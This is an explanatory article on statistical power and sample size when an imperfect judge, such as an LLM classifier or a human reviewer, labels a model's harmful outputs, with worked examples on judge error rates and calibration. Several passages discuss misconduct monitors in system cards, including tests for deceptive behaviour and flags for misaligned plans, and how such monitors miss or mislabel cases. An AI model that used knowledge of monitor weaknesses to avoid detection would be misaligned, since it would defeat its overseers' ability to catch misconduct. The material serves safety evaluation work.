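# Statistical power and sample size when an imperfect judge labels a model's harmful outputs

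## How judge errors distort a measured harm rate, and what statistical power means

Companies that build large language models test them for harmful behaviour before release, and often again when the model changes. They usually run the model on a set of prompts and count how many outputs are harmful under a written definition. The share of outputs that truly meet the definition is the model's harmful-output rate on those prompts. Careful human review of every output is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a judge instead, which may be a second language model instructed to recognise harm, a smaller classifier trained for the task, or a person working quickly. The judge labels each output as harmful or harmless, and some of its labels are wrong.

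A measured harm rate varies by chance because the sample is finite, even when the model has not changed. The judge's mistakes also distort the rate, and a larger sample does not remove them. Statisticians usually account for chance with a power calculation, which estimates how many outputs an evaluator needs to collect to be likely to detect a real change. The textbook version assumes that every label is correct. Epidemiologists were already concerned about that assumption in the 1950s, because they compared disease rates between groups of people whose diagnoses were sometimes wrong. Much of the theory that applies to AI judges comes from their work.

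For example, a developer might have an old model with a harmful-output rate of 4% and a new one with a rate of 2%, without knowing either rate. To find out whether the rate has changed, the developer samples n outputs from each model, independently and on the same kind of prompts, and has a judge flag the harmful ones.

### The calculation with perfect labels

Suppose for now that the judge never errs. The developer runs a significance test, assuming that the two rates are equal and rejecting that assumption only if the measured difference is larger than chance would readily produce. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), an introduction to the subject for heart and chest surgeons, explains what someone planning such a test has to specify beforehand.

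A sample size calculation needs a significance level, which is the probability that the test indicates a change when there is none. This is conventionally 5%, and a "two-sided" test splits that 5% between apparent rises and apparent falls. The calculation also needs the power, which is the probability that the test detects a true change of a stated size, conventionally 80% or 90%. The stated size is the smallest change of interest. Hickey and colleagues insist that the statistician cannot supply it and that someone who understands the stakes has to say what difference would matter. In the running example, it is a fall from 4% to 2%. The calculation also requires the outcome's variance, but for a yes-or-no outcome the rates determine this, since an outcome that occurs with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

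The sample size then follows in a few steps. The difference between two measured rates has a standard error (its typical luck-driven wobble) of √{[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n}. A two-sided 5% test announces a change when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So p1 − p2 must equal (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors, and solving for n gives

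n = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where the z-values are the 1.96 and the 0.84. It is the general formula for comparing two averages, as in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, with p(1 − p) in place of each group's variance. For 4% against 2%, the squared sum of the z-values is 7.849 (keeping more decimals than shown above), the two variances add to 0.0384 + 0.0196 = 0.058, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The result is 1,138.1, or 1,139 outputs per model after rounding up. Hickey and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which pools the two rates in one of its terms, and it gives 1,141. Nothing hangs on the choice here.

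With 1,139 outputs per model, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a difference between the measured rates is statistically significant once it reaches about 1.4 points. If the true gap is 2 points, the test detects it 80% of the time. With only 500 outputs per model, the power drops to about 46%, so a developer running that test would more often than not report "no significant change" when the harm rate had in fact halved.

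The required n also depends heavily on the size of the change. Hickey and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the difference quadruples the sample. This is only approximate for rates, because the variance changes too. Detecting a fall from 4% to 3% takes 5,298 outputs per model, about 4.7 times as many as a fall from 4% to 2%. Rare harms need large samples for the same reason. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, and the formula above gives the same figure. Kaur then computes the power of eight public safety benchmarks, at their actual sizes, to detect that fall. It ranges from 14.9% for a set of 250 prompts to 59.3% for a set of 2,100. Those percentages match a one-sided test, which looks for change in only one direction; a two-sided test on the largest set would have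 power of about 47%. The harm rates are Kaur's assumptions, and not all eight benchmarks measure harmful outputs (one measures needless refusals), so the figures reflect sample size and are weak evidence about the benchmarks' quality. None of the eight is large enough to detect the fall reliably, even with a judge that makes no mistakes.

### What the judge does to one rate

An evaluator identifies a judge's errors by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are treated as the truth and usually come from careful human review. The judge has two error rates, which evaluators need to keep separate.

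Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags an output that is truly harmful. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes an output that is truly harmless, so 1 − Sp is its false-positive rate. Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, cites a 1947 paper by Yerushalmy for the pair, which has been standard in medical testing ever since. The running example uses a judge with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95. On 1,000 outputs from the old model, of which 40 are truly harmful, that judge would on average produce these counts:

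| Old model, 1,000 outputs | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Judge passes | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 36 of the 40 harmful outputs (90%) and 48 of the 960 harmless ones (5%). More than half of the flags are therefore false, because harmless outputs are so much more common. The developer sees only the share of outputs flagged, which is 8.4%, while the true harm rate is 4%.

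The flagged share is the apparent rate, q. The table shows how it arises: harmful outputs contribute Se × p and harmless ones contribute (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Adding the two and collecting the terms in p gives

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

which is a straight line in the true rate. It starts at the false-positive rate, 5% here, and climbs by 0.85 of a point for every point of true harm. For the new model, q = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 6.7%. In counts, the judge flags 18 of the 20 harmful outputs and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, 67 in all.

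Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same line and show that the apparent rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. For the judge in the running example, this crossover is at one third. Harm rates in safety testing are mostly far below that, so a judge like this one will make nearly every model look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues count "correct" answers where a safety evaluator counts harmful ones, so their error rates can be misread if borrowed directly. When a paper treats harmless or correct outputs as its positive class, its sensitivity is the safety evaluator's specificity, and vice versa.

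### What the judge does to a difference

An inflated rate need not matter much to a developer who only wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the false-positive rate enters both apparent rates equally and cancels on subtraction:

q1 − q2 = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p1 − p2)

The multiplier is Youden's J, which is 0.85 for the running judge, so a true difference of 2 points appears as 1.7. The relative distortion is much greater because both measured rates include a 5-point floor. When the true harm rate halves from 4% to 2%, the measured rate falls by only about a fifth, from 8.4% to 6.7%.

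J can run from −1 to 1. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a linear filter on the true difference. When J is between 0 and 1, the filter shrinks the difference but keeps its sign, so the safer model still has the lower expected apparent rate. A judge with J = 0 flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its labels carry no information. A negative J reverses the expected ranking of the models. A judge can miss most positive cases and still have a positive J. In an example from the paper, a judge finds only a quarter of the positive cases but has a specificity of 97.5%, which gives a J of 0.225.

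Collot and colleagues also compare two judges of safety violations on the same 1,000 human-labelled outputs. One has Se 0.76 and Sp 0.85, the other Se 0.57 and Sp 0.92. The second is more accurate, 90% against 85%, largely because it is better at passing harmless outputs and most of the outputs are harmless. The first has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, and they recommend choosing by J. J is the right measure of how faithfully a judge preserves a difference, but the judge with the larger J does not always need the smaller sample, because false positives add noise to the measured rate as well as raising it. At true rates of 4% and 2%, the second judge would need slightly fewer outputs than the first.

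Judge errors shrink the measured difference on average, but a single run can differ from that average. With 1,139 outputs per model and the judge from the running example, the standard error of the measured difference is about 1.1 points, compared with 0.7 with perfect labels. With this judge, the measured difference is larger than the true 2 points in nearly 40% of runs and has the wrong sign in about 6%, compared with about 0.3% with perfect labels.

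### False alarms, lost power and the early history

In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), Bross examined how misclassification affects the conclusions of ordinary significance tests. One of his examples is close to the present problem. A large mental-health survey cannot afford a psychiatrist for every respondent, so the researchers build a questionnaire scale on a small subsample and classify everyone else by a cut-off score, knowing that some people will be misclassified in each direction.

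Judge errors don't change the test's false-alarm rate if the judge makes them at the same rates on both models. If the new model is no safer and both true harm rates are 4%, the judge has an 8.4% chance of flagging any output, whichever model produced it. The test is still comparing two equal rates, so it raises a false alarm 5% of the time, as designed. Even a judge that labels by coin flip flags half of each model's outputs and leaves the false-alarm rate at 5%. Assakul and Proctor (1967), in *Testing independence in two-way contingency tables with data subject to misclassification*, reach the same conclusion for larger tables, provided that the errors in one classification are independent of the other. Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005), in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, credit the result to Bross and checked it by simulating genetic studies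 in which 5% or 15% of diagnoses were wrong. The false-alarm rate stayed within 0.002 of its nominal level.

The guarantee holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. If it flags one model's harmless outputs more often than the other's, the measured harm rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues (1980), in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, warn that even slight shifts in sensitivity and specificity as the rate changes can dramatically affect power.

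Bross also showed that judge errors reduce power even when the error rates are the same for both models. A developer who planned for 80% power with 1,139 outputs per model would have only about 34% power with the judge from the running example. In 1956, Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb responded with tables that give a multiplier for each pair of error rates. Multiplying the ordinary sample size by that factor restores the planned power.

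Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, restated the shrinkage formula and made its assumptions explicit: the error rates must be the same in both groups, and nobody may be in the wrong group. An evaluator comparing two models largely meets the second assumption, because the logs record which model wrote each output. With 10% false positive and 10% false negative rates in diagnosis and no errors in group assignment, the measured difference is 80% of the true difference. Adding 10% errors in assigning people to two equally large groups reduces it to 64%. Gullen and colleagues also noted that the measured difference has the correct direction if every error rate is below 50%, though this condition isn't necessary.

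The number of mistakes a judge makes varies from run to run, so their claim that a significant result with faulty labels implies a significant result with true ones is too strong. It treats the shrinkage as exact in every sample, and they themselves caution that sampling variation can make an observed difference larger than the one between the populations. An investigator who knows the error rates can convert the apparent rates back into true ones, which removes the bias from the estimate. They suggest that this would also recover the planned power without a larger sample, but the developer still has to collect the extra outputs. The conversion divides the apparent difference by J, which turns 1.7 points into 2.0, but it also divides the standard error by J, which turns about 1.1 points into 1.3. The test depends on the ratio of the two, which stays at about 1.5.

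## Measuring the judge's error rates

The running example assumes the developer knows that the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. In practice, the developer has to estimate both rates by comparing the judge's labels with human reference labels on a sample of outputs, called the calibration set. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to choose the right outputs and keep the human labels independent of the judge's.

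### Building the calibration set

The developer has to settle on a judge before measuring its error rates. For a language-model judge, that means fixing the model version, the instructions and, if the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, the cut-off. Apollo Research (2026), in a post on monitoring AI agents, notes that a user can turn any severity scale into a yes-or-no decision, for example by counting every score of 7 or more as a detection. Lowering the cut-off to 5 will usually make the judge flag more of both the harmful and the harmless outputs, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The measured error rates therefore apply only to one cut-off and one version of the judge.

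The outputs should be a random sample from the models and prompts that the developer intends to test, because the judge's error rates can depend heavily on the material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the example of a judge that marked a language model's answers to exam questions as right or wrong. On answers from the same model, its J was 0.64 in mathematics (95% interval 0.55 to 0.73) and 0.18 in biology (0.03 to 0.34). This isn't a safety task, but J is the same whichever label counts as positive, so the figures apply here unchanged. With that judge, a true difference of 2 points between two models would appear as about 1.3 points in mathematics and less than 0.4 in biology. A developer who calibrated the judge on mathematics and then compared models in biology would plan a test that was far too small.

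When harm is rare, a random sample contains few harmful outputs. At a harm rate of 3%, 500 outputs include only about 15. Collot and colleagues would ideally have equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, but they explain that evaluators seldom manage this because nobody knows the true labels until humans have assigned them. Discarding surplus harmless outputs then wastes labels already paid for, and adding extra harmful ones makes the set unlike the outputs the judge will label. They also want the set to include outputs from several models, since a judge may treat models differently.

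Collot and colleagues describe sensitivity and specificity as stable whatever the proportion of harmful outputs. This is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the harmful outputs in the calibration set are of the same kind as those in the test. If a developer fills the calibration set with blatant examples from an old collection, the measured sensitivity will be too high for a model whose harmful outputs are subtle.

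The people who assign the reference labels should not see the judge's verdicts. Suppose the running judge labels 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are harmful. It misses 30 of those and wrongly flags 485 of the 9,700 harmless ones. If labellers who can see its verdicts go along with a fifth of its mistakes, the calibration set will show a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%, both slightly flattering. The damage to the reference harm rate is worse. It rises from 3.0% to 3.9%, because the labellers accept 97 false flags as real harms and overlook only 6 real ones. (Labellers who cannot see the verdicts make mistakes too, which the next section takes up.)

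The judge and the labellers also need the same written definition of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a case where the definitions differed. OpenAI used a monitor, a second model that looks for misconduct in a model's written reasoning, on a group of tests for deceptive behaviour. The monitor's sensitivity and specificity were both lower than they had been for an earlier model. Staff read the disputed cases and found that the monitor often flagged behaviour as broadly suspicious, while the test's own grader was looking for one particular failure. OpenAI concluded that this mismatch might explain much of the apparent decline, and said it would leave the test out of future system cards until it had fixed the problem.

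Developers usually tune a judge by rewriting its instructions or moving its cut-off until it does well on some labelled examples. Collot and colleagues advise keeping those examples out of the calibration set. Otherwise the developer will tend to choose a version that did well partly by luck, and will overestimate its accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the instructions on 50 harmful examples, and every version has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the best version will on average catch about 97% of those examples but only 90% of new ones.

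A report should give each error rate with its confidence interval and the counts behind it. If a random sample of 500 outputs contains 15 harmful ones and the judge catches 14, its measured sensitivity is 93%, but the 95% interval runs from 70% to 99%. The specificity estimate is much more precise because the sample contains 485 harmless outputs. If the judge passes 461 of them, the interval is 93% to 97%. These intervals use the Wilson formula, which is standard for proportions. The simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would put the upper end for sensitivity above 100%. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval separately for each model in a comparison.

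Small counts are a problem even for large developers. For some monitor tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI withholds a result if there are fewer than three positive cases. That is a low bar, since a monitor that catches three out of three could still have a sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 100%. In one comparison on the card, the difference between two models came mostly from two missed cases.

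### Why accuracy, agreement and precision cannot stand in

Evaluators often report other measures of a judge: its accuracy (the share of its labels that are right), its agreement with human labellers, or its precision (the share of its flags that are right). All three depend on how common harm is in the set used to measure them. The table shows the values the judge from the running example would have on two sets, one with 3% harmful outputs and one with 50%.

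| Measure | 3% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 36% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, changes most with the harm rate. The judge here flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 outputs at a 3% harm rate, it flags 270 harmful outputs and 485 harmless ones, so its precision is 36%. At a 50% harm rate, it flags 4,500 harmful outputs and 250 harmless ones, so its precision is 95%. F1 also changes because it combines precision with sensitivity.

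Agreement between two labellers is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. At a 3% harm rate, two labellers who both pass most outputs would agree about 90% of the time by chance, so a judge can exceed chance agreement by only about 10 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changes in the table, but it can rank a useless judge above a useful one. At a 3% harm rate, a judge that passes everything has a J of 0 but is right 97% of the time, more often than the judge in the running example.

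High accuracy on a selected set is just as hard to interpret. *JailMeter*, a judge published in 2026, was right on 97.27% of 330 human-labelled outputs, none of which were refusals, so it made nine mistakes. Suppose half of the 330 were harmful. If all nine mistakes were false flags, the false-positive rate would be about 5.5%, and at a 3% harm rate most flags would be wrong. If they were all missed harms instead, the accuracy would be the same but there would be no false flags.

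Collot and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters by simulating 100,000 choices among three judges with randomly drawn error rates. For each measure, they counted how often the judge with the highest score was also the best at ranking five models by harm rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it ranks judges exactly as J does. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. They drew the error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so many of the simulated judges were worse than any a developer would consider, and the gap may be different among realistic candidates.

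Precision is useful to a reviewer who reads the flagged outputs and wants to know how many will turn out to be real. But it can be very low even when false alarms are extremely rare. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 4 means that an action belongs to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI notes that, outside synthetic tests, every level-4 flag so far has been a mistake. The monitor's precision at that level is therefore zero on real traffic, because there have been no real cases to find. Yet it raised no level-4 flags in two simulated deployments of 54,218 tasks each.

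### When humans check only the flagged outputs

To measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, human reviewers need to read some of the outputs it passed as well as those it flagged. Reviewing only the flagged outputs measures precision, but it leaves out the harmful outputs that the judge missed, which are needed to measure sensitivity, and the harmless outputs that it correctly passed, which are needed to measure specificity. Evaluators are tempted to skip the passed outputs when harm is rare, because almost all of them are harmless and paying people to read them seems wasteful.

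In the example of 10,000 outputs, reviewers who read the 755 flagged ones would find 270 harms. They would get the same counts from a worse model and a worse judge. If 6% of the outputs were harmful and the judge had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of about 95%, it would also flag 755 outputs, 270 of them harmful. But the first judge missed 30 harms, while the second would miss 330.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. The remedy is to check a random sample of the passed outputs as well, and to weight each checked output by the number of outputs it represents. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the 755 flagged outputs and find 72 harmful ones, which scales up to 272. They also read 400 of the 9,245 passed outputs and find one harmful one, which scales up to 23. The estimated sensitivity is 272 out of 295, or 92%. This estimate is imprecise, because it would have been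 100% if the reviewers had found no harmful outputs among the 400 and 85% if they had found two, and either could easily happen by chance.

The problem is harder to spot when one judge selects the outputs that evaluators then use to check another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available models on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, presented both plainly and in several adversarial forms. The automated judge StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and only those above 0.5 went to human labellers. The labellers rated them on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance, and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. They then compared four other judges with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 outputs,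 half of them harmful for each combination of model and method.

The judges did little better than chance. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text but 53% according to one of its captions. HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of one model's outputs to plain requests and 58% of another's. When half the outputs are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so J is twice the accuracy minus one. That makes the classifier's J about −0.10 for the first model and 0.16 for the second.

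These figures apply only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The harmless outputs in the study are therefore ones it flagged wrongly, and plain refusals, which any judge would probably pass, are mostly missing. This could make another judge's specificity look much too low. If two judges each wrongly flag 485 of 9,700 harmless outputs, each has a specificity of 95%. But if the second judge also wrongly flags 60% of the first judge's 485, its specificity measured on those 485 is only 40%. Its measured sensitivity could be too high, because the labellers never see the harmful outputs that the first judge missed, which may be the subtle ones.

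The selection would cause no problem if the two judges' errors were independent within the truly harmful outputs and within the truly harmless ones. Schwinn and colleagues found that three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the other judges were wrong. That suggests the judges share weaknesses, although a group of judges that all flag too many outputs would show the same pattern without shared weaknesses. The study is good evidence that judges perform poorly on the contested outputs, but it does not estimate their sensitivity or specificity on unselected outputs, which a sample-size plan needs.

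Schwinn and colleagues also make a mistake in describing their data. They report 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. (The paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place.) Either the counts or the percentages are swapped, so StrongREJECT's precision, the harmful share of the outputs it flagged, is either 22% or 78%. They write that ratings become rarer from 1 to 5, which favours the lower figure.

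### Published error rates for safety judges

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared HarmBench's classifier, a language model trained specifically to label harmful outputs, with three general-purpose chat models instructed to act as graders. The comparison used 596 model outputs from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each output, and Gao used the majority label as the reference.

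Gao reports precision, sensitivity (as "recall") and accuracy, but not specificity. These figures imply counts of 270 harmful and 326 harmless outputs. The table gives the resulting error rates, along with those of the two judges in Collot and colleagues' study. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the counts and assume that outputs are independent.

| Judge | Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
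|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | HarmBench validation set, 596 outputs, 45% harmful | 97% (95–99) | 84% (80–88) | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, instructed | Same | 65% (59–70) | 87% (83–91) | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructed | Same | 17% (13–22) | 99% (97–100) | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instructed | Same | 6% (4–9) | 99% (98–100) | 0.05 |
| First violation judge | Meta's private set, 1,000 outputs, 8.3% harmful | 76% (66–84) | 85% (83–88) | 0.61 |
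| Second violation judge | Same | 57% (46–67) | 92% (91–94) | 0.49 |

The measured harm rate depends heavily on the judge. On the same 596 outputs, of which 45% are harmful, the classifier flags 53%, Phi 36%, the larger Qwen model 8% and the smaller one 3%. Gao concludes that the classifier flags too much and the chat models miss harm. That describes the two Qwen models but not Phi, which wrongly flags 13% of the harmless outputs, against the classifier's 16%, and has lower precision than the classifier (81% against 83.5%). The chat models are small ones from 2024, and Gao did not tune their instructions and concedes that the wording may explain some of the misses. The results are therefore weak evidence about a judge built on a leading model of 2026.

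The classifier's precision of 83.5% also depends heavily on the test set's harm rate. At a harm rate of 3%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 16% of the outputs it flags would be harmful.

HarmBench's classifier has a J of 0.81 in Gao's study and close to zero for the two models in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Several differences could contribute to this gap. Gao's study used HarmBench's validation set, which exists to check this classifier, whereas StrongREJECT selected the outputs in the other study. The definitions of harm may differ too, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the content was wrong or useless. Neither figure is safe to use for a new model and a new set of prompts.

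Both studies recommend correcting a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In the running example, the judge's precision is 43% on the old model and 27% on the new one, which produces fewer harms. Multiplying the apparent rates of 8.4% and 6.7% by these gives 3.6% and 1.8%. Each is 90% of the true rate, because the correction removes the false flags but does not restore the harms that the judge missed. The result is much worse if the developer applies one precision to both models. With the 36% precision measured on a calibration set with a 3% harm rate, the corrected rates are 3.0% and 2.4%, a difference of 0.6 points when the true difference is 2.

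The developers of the leading models also publish some information about their judges in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new releases. Anthropic writes that the classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5.1 give fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. This comparison doesn't include the error rates that a sample-size calculation needs. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI charts its monitor's sensitivity and specificity across a suite of 13 evaluations. In that card and one other, OpenAI also multiplies the two rates into a single score called g-mean², which doesn't show which rate is higher. A score of 0.54 could come from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, or from one with the figures reversed. At a 3% harm rate, the first judge would flag 41.5% of all outputs and the second 11.5%.

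Readers can use counts in the GPT-6 Astra card to work out a limit on one of the monitor's error rates. In the simulated deployments, the monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above on Astra's 54,218 tasks (0.063%) and 73 on the tasks of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). If nearly all of the tasks were free of such behaviour, the monitor's specificity was at least about 99.9% on both models, even if every flag was false. The counts put no comparable limit on its sensitivity, because a monitor that raised 34 flags could have caught nearly every serious case or missed hundreds.

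## Allowing for mistakes in the human labels

Researchers who calibrate a judge treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues also assume that labellers either never disagree or settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. But labellers get tired, misread outputs and interpret the definition of harm differently. How much this matters depends on whether people label the whole test or only provide the labels used to calibrate an automated judge.

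### When people label the whole test

If people label every output from both models, they are the judge, so the formulas for judge errors apply unchanged. Suppose a careful reviewer has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, so J is 0.93. When the true harm rates are 4% and 2%, this reviewer flags 5.7% and 3.9% of outputs on average, and the true difference of 2 points appears as 1.86 points.

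With 1,139 outputs per model, the labeling errors reduce the power from 80% to about 55%. Most of the loss comes from the noise that the false flags add, since the smaller difference alone would reduce the power only to 74%.

When several people share the labeling, the developer should give each of them a random mix of outputs from both models, without saying which model wrote what. Otherwise a strict reviewer could make one model look worse.

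### When human labels are the reference

The same reviewer's mistakes cause a bigger problem when the labels serve as the reference for an automated judge. In a set of 10,000 outputs with a harm rate of 3%, the reviewer correctly flags 285 of the 300 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 194 of the 9,700 harmless ones. The "harmful" reference group therefore contains 479 outputs, about 40% of which are harmless.

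Suppose the judge from the running example (Se 0.90, Sp 0.95) makes its mistakes independently of the reviewer's. Of the 479 outputs the reviewer labeled harmful, the judge flags about 256 of the 285 that really are harmful and about 10 of the 194 that are not. It correctly passes the other 184 harmless outputs, but they count as missed harms because the reviewer labeled them harmful. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 266 out of 479, or 56%. Its measured specificity hardly changes, at 94.9%, because only 15 of the 9,521 outputs the reviewer passed are harmful.

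Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive general formulas for these distortions. With independent mistakes, their result for sensitivity can be written as

measured Se = true Se − (false share of the "harmful" reference labels) × J

which here is 0.90 − 0.405 × 0.85 = 0.556. The reviewer's missed harms affect the result only slightly, by changing the size of the "harmful" group. If the reviewer never flagged a harmless output, the judge's measured sensitivity would be right on average, however many harms the reviewer missed.

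A developer who treated the measured figures as correct would think that J was 0.50 instead of 0.85. Using those figures to correct the apparent rates of 8.4% and 6.7% gives harm rates of 6.5% and 3.1%, a fall of 3.4 points when the true fall is 2 points. The developer would also expect a true 2-point difference to appear as 1 point, and so would plan for about two and a half times as many outputs as the test needs.

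A developer who knows the reviewer's own error rates can undo the distortion, provided that the two sets of mistakes are independent. The reviewer's flagged share of 4.79% implies a harm rate of 3%, so 285 of the flagged outputs and 15 of the passed ones should be harmful. The judge flagged about 266 outputs in the reviewer's "harmful" group and 489 in the "harmless" group, which gives two equations:

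285 × Se + 194 × (1 − Sp) = 266.2

15 × Se + 9,506 × (1 − Sp) = 488.8

Solving them returns the true values, 0.90 and 0.95.

### When the judge and the reviewer make the same mistakes

It is often doubtful that the judge and the human reviewer make errors independently. Both might mislabel a news report about a bombing as harmful, especially if the reviewer is hurried, and both might miss a harmful instruction buried in a long technical answer. Developers may also have trained the judge on labels from the same people. The table shows how the judge's measured error rates depend on how often its errors coincide with the reviewer's, with the true error rates of both held fixed.

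| Overlap between the two sets of mistakes | Measured Se | Measured Sp | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94.7% | 0.48 |
| As much as chance produces (independent) | 56% | 94.9% | 0.50 |
| As much as possible | 97% | 96.9% | 0.94 |
| *True values* | *90%* | *95%* | *0.85* |

In the third row, the judge repeats all 194 of the reviewer's false flags and misses all 15 harms the reviewer missed. These shared mistakes count as correct against the reference, so the judge looks better than it is. At this harm rate, that happens only when the overlap is very large. If the judge and the reviewer miss harms independently, the judge would have to repeat about 90% of the reviewer's false flags for its measured sensitivity to reach its true sensitivity of 90%. If it repeated half of them, its measured sensitivity would be only 74%.

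The developer cannot see the overlap without knowing the true labels. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) therefore calculates the range of true error rates that could have produced the observed counts. In one example, a rapid COVID-19 test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with a laboratory test. If the laboratory test itself misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%. The upper end applies if the rapid test misses every infection the laboratory test misses.

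The range there is narrow because the laboratory test is assumed to have no false positives. The same reasoning gives a much wider range for the judge. Even if the developer knows the reviewer's error rates exactly, the counts in the two equations above fit any judge sensitivity from 24% to 94%. This is because a weak judge that wrongly flags many of the same outputs as the reviewer can produce the same data as a good judge that makes different mistakes.

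### Majority votes and adjudication

The most direct remedy is to improve the reference labels. If three reviewers with the error rates above label each output independently and the majority decides, a harmless output gets a false label only when at least two reviewers flag it. The probability of this is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%, compared with 2% for one reviewer. The chance of missing a harmful output falls from 5% to 0.7%. At a 3% harm rate, fewer than 4% of the "harmful" labels are then false, and the judge's measured sensitivity is 87%.

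These figures also depend on the reviewers making errors independently of one another. Suppose 1% of harmless outputs look so much like harmful ones that every reviewer flags them, and each reviewer's remaining false flags are independent. If each reviewer's overall false-positive rate is still 2%, the majority's rate is 1.03% instead of 0.12%, and adding more reviewers would never bring it below 1%.

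Labeling takes less work if two reviewers label every output and an adjudicator settles only their disagreements. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, they would disagree on about 409 of the 10,000 outputs and agree on a wrong label for about five. If the adjudicator is no more accurate than they are, the result is the same as a three-person majority vote.

Some evaluators instead ask an expert to settle the cases where the human reviewer and the automated judge disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. Subtil and colleagues report that it has been heavily criticized because the reference labels then depend partly on the test being evaluated, but they found it the best of the methods they compared in some scenarios. In the running example, if the judge's and reviewer's mistakes are independent and the expert is always right, re-reading about 700 outputs brings the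 judge's measured sensitivity to 91%, close to the true value. If the mistakes overlap completely, the expert sides with the reviewer every time and the measured sensitivity stays at 97%. To find shared mistakes, the expert also has to read a random sample of the outputs on which the judge and reviewer agree.

### Estimating error rates without a perfect reference

Latent-class models estimate every rater's error rates without treating any rater as correct. The simplest version assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden classes, harmful or harmless, and that the raters' mistakes are independent within each class. Walter and Irwig (1988) review these methods in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* and show when the data contain enough information to use them.

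Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no labels. The pattern frequencies have to add up to the total, so only seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates for each rater. The model gives each pattern a probability. For example, the probability that all three raters flag an output is

p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

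The analyst looks for the values that best fit the observed patterns. One common method takes the majority labels as a first guess at the truth and calculates each rater's error rates from them. It then uses those error rates to work out how likely each item is to be positive, and repeats the two calculations until the results barely change.

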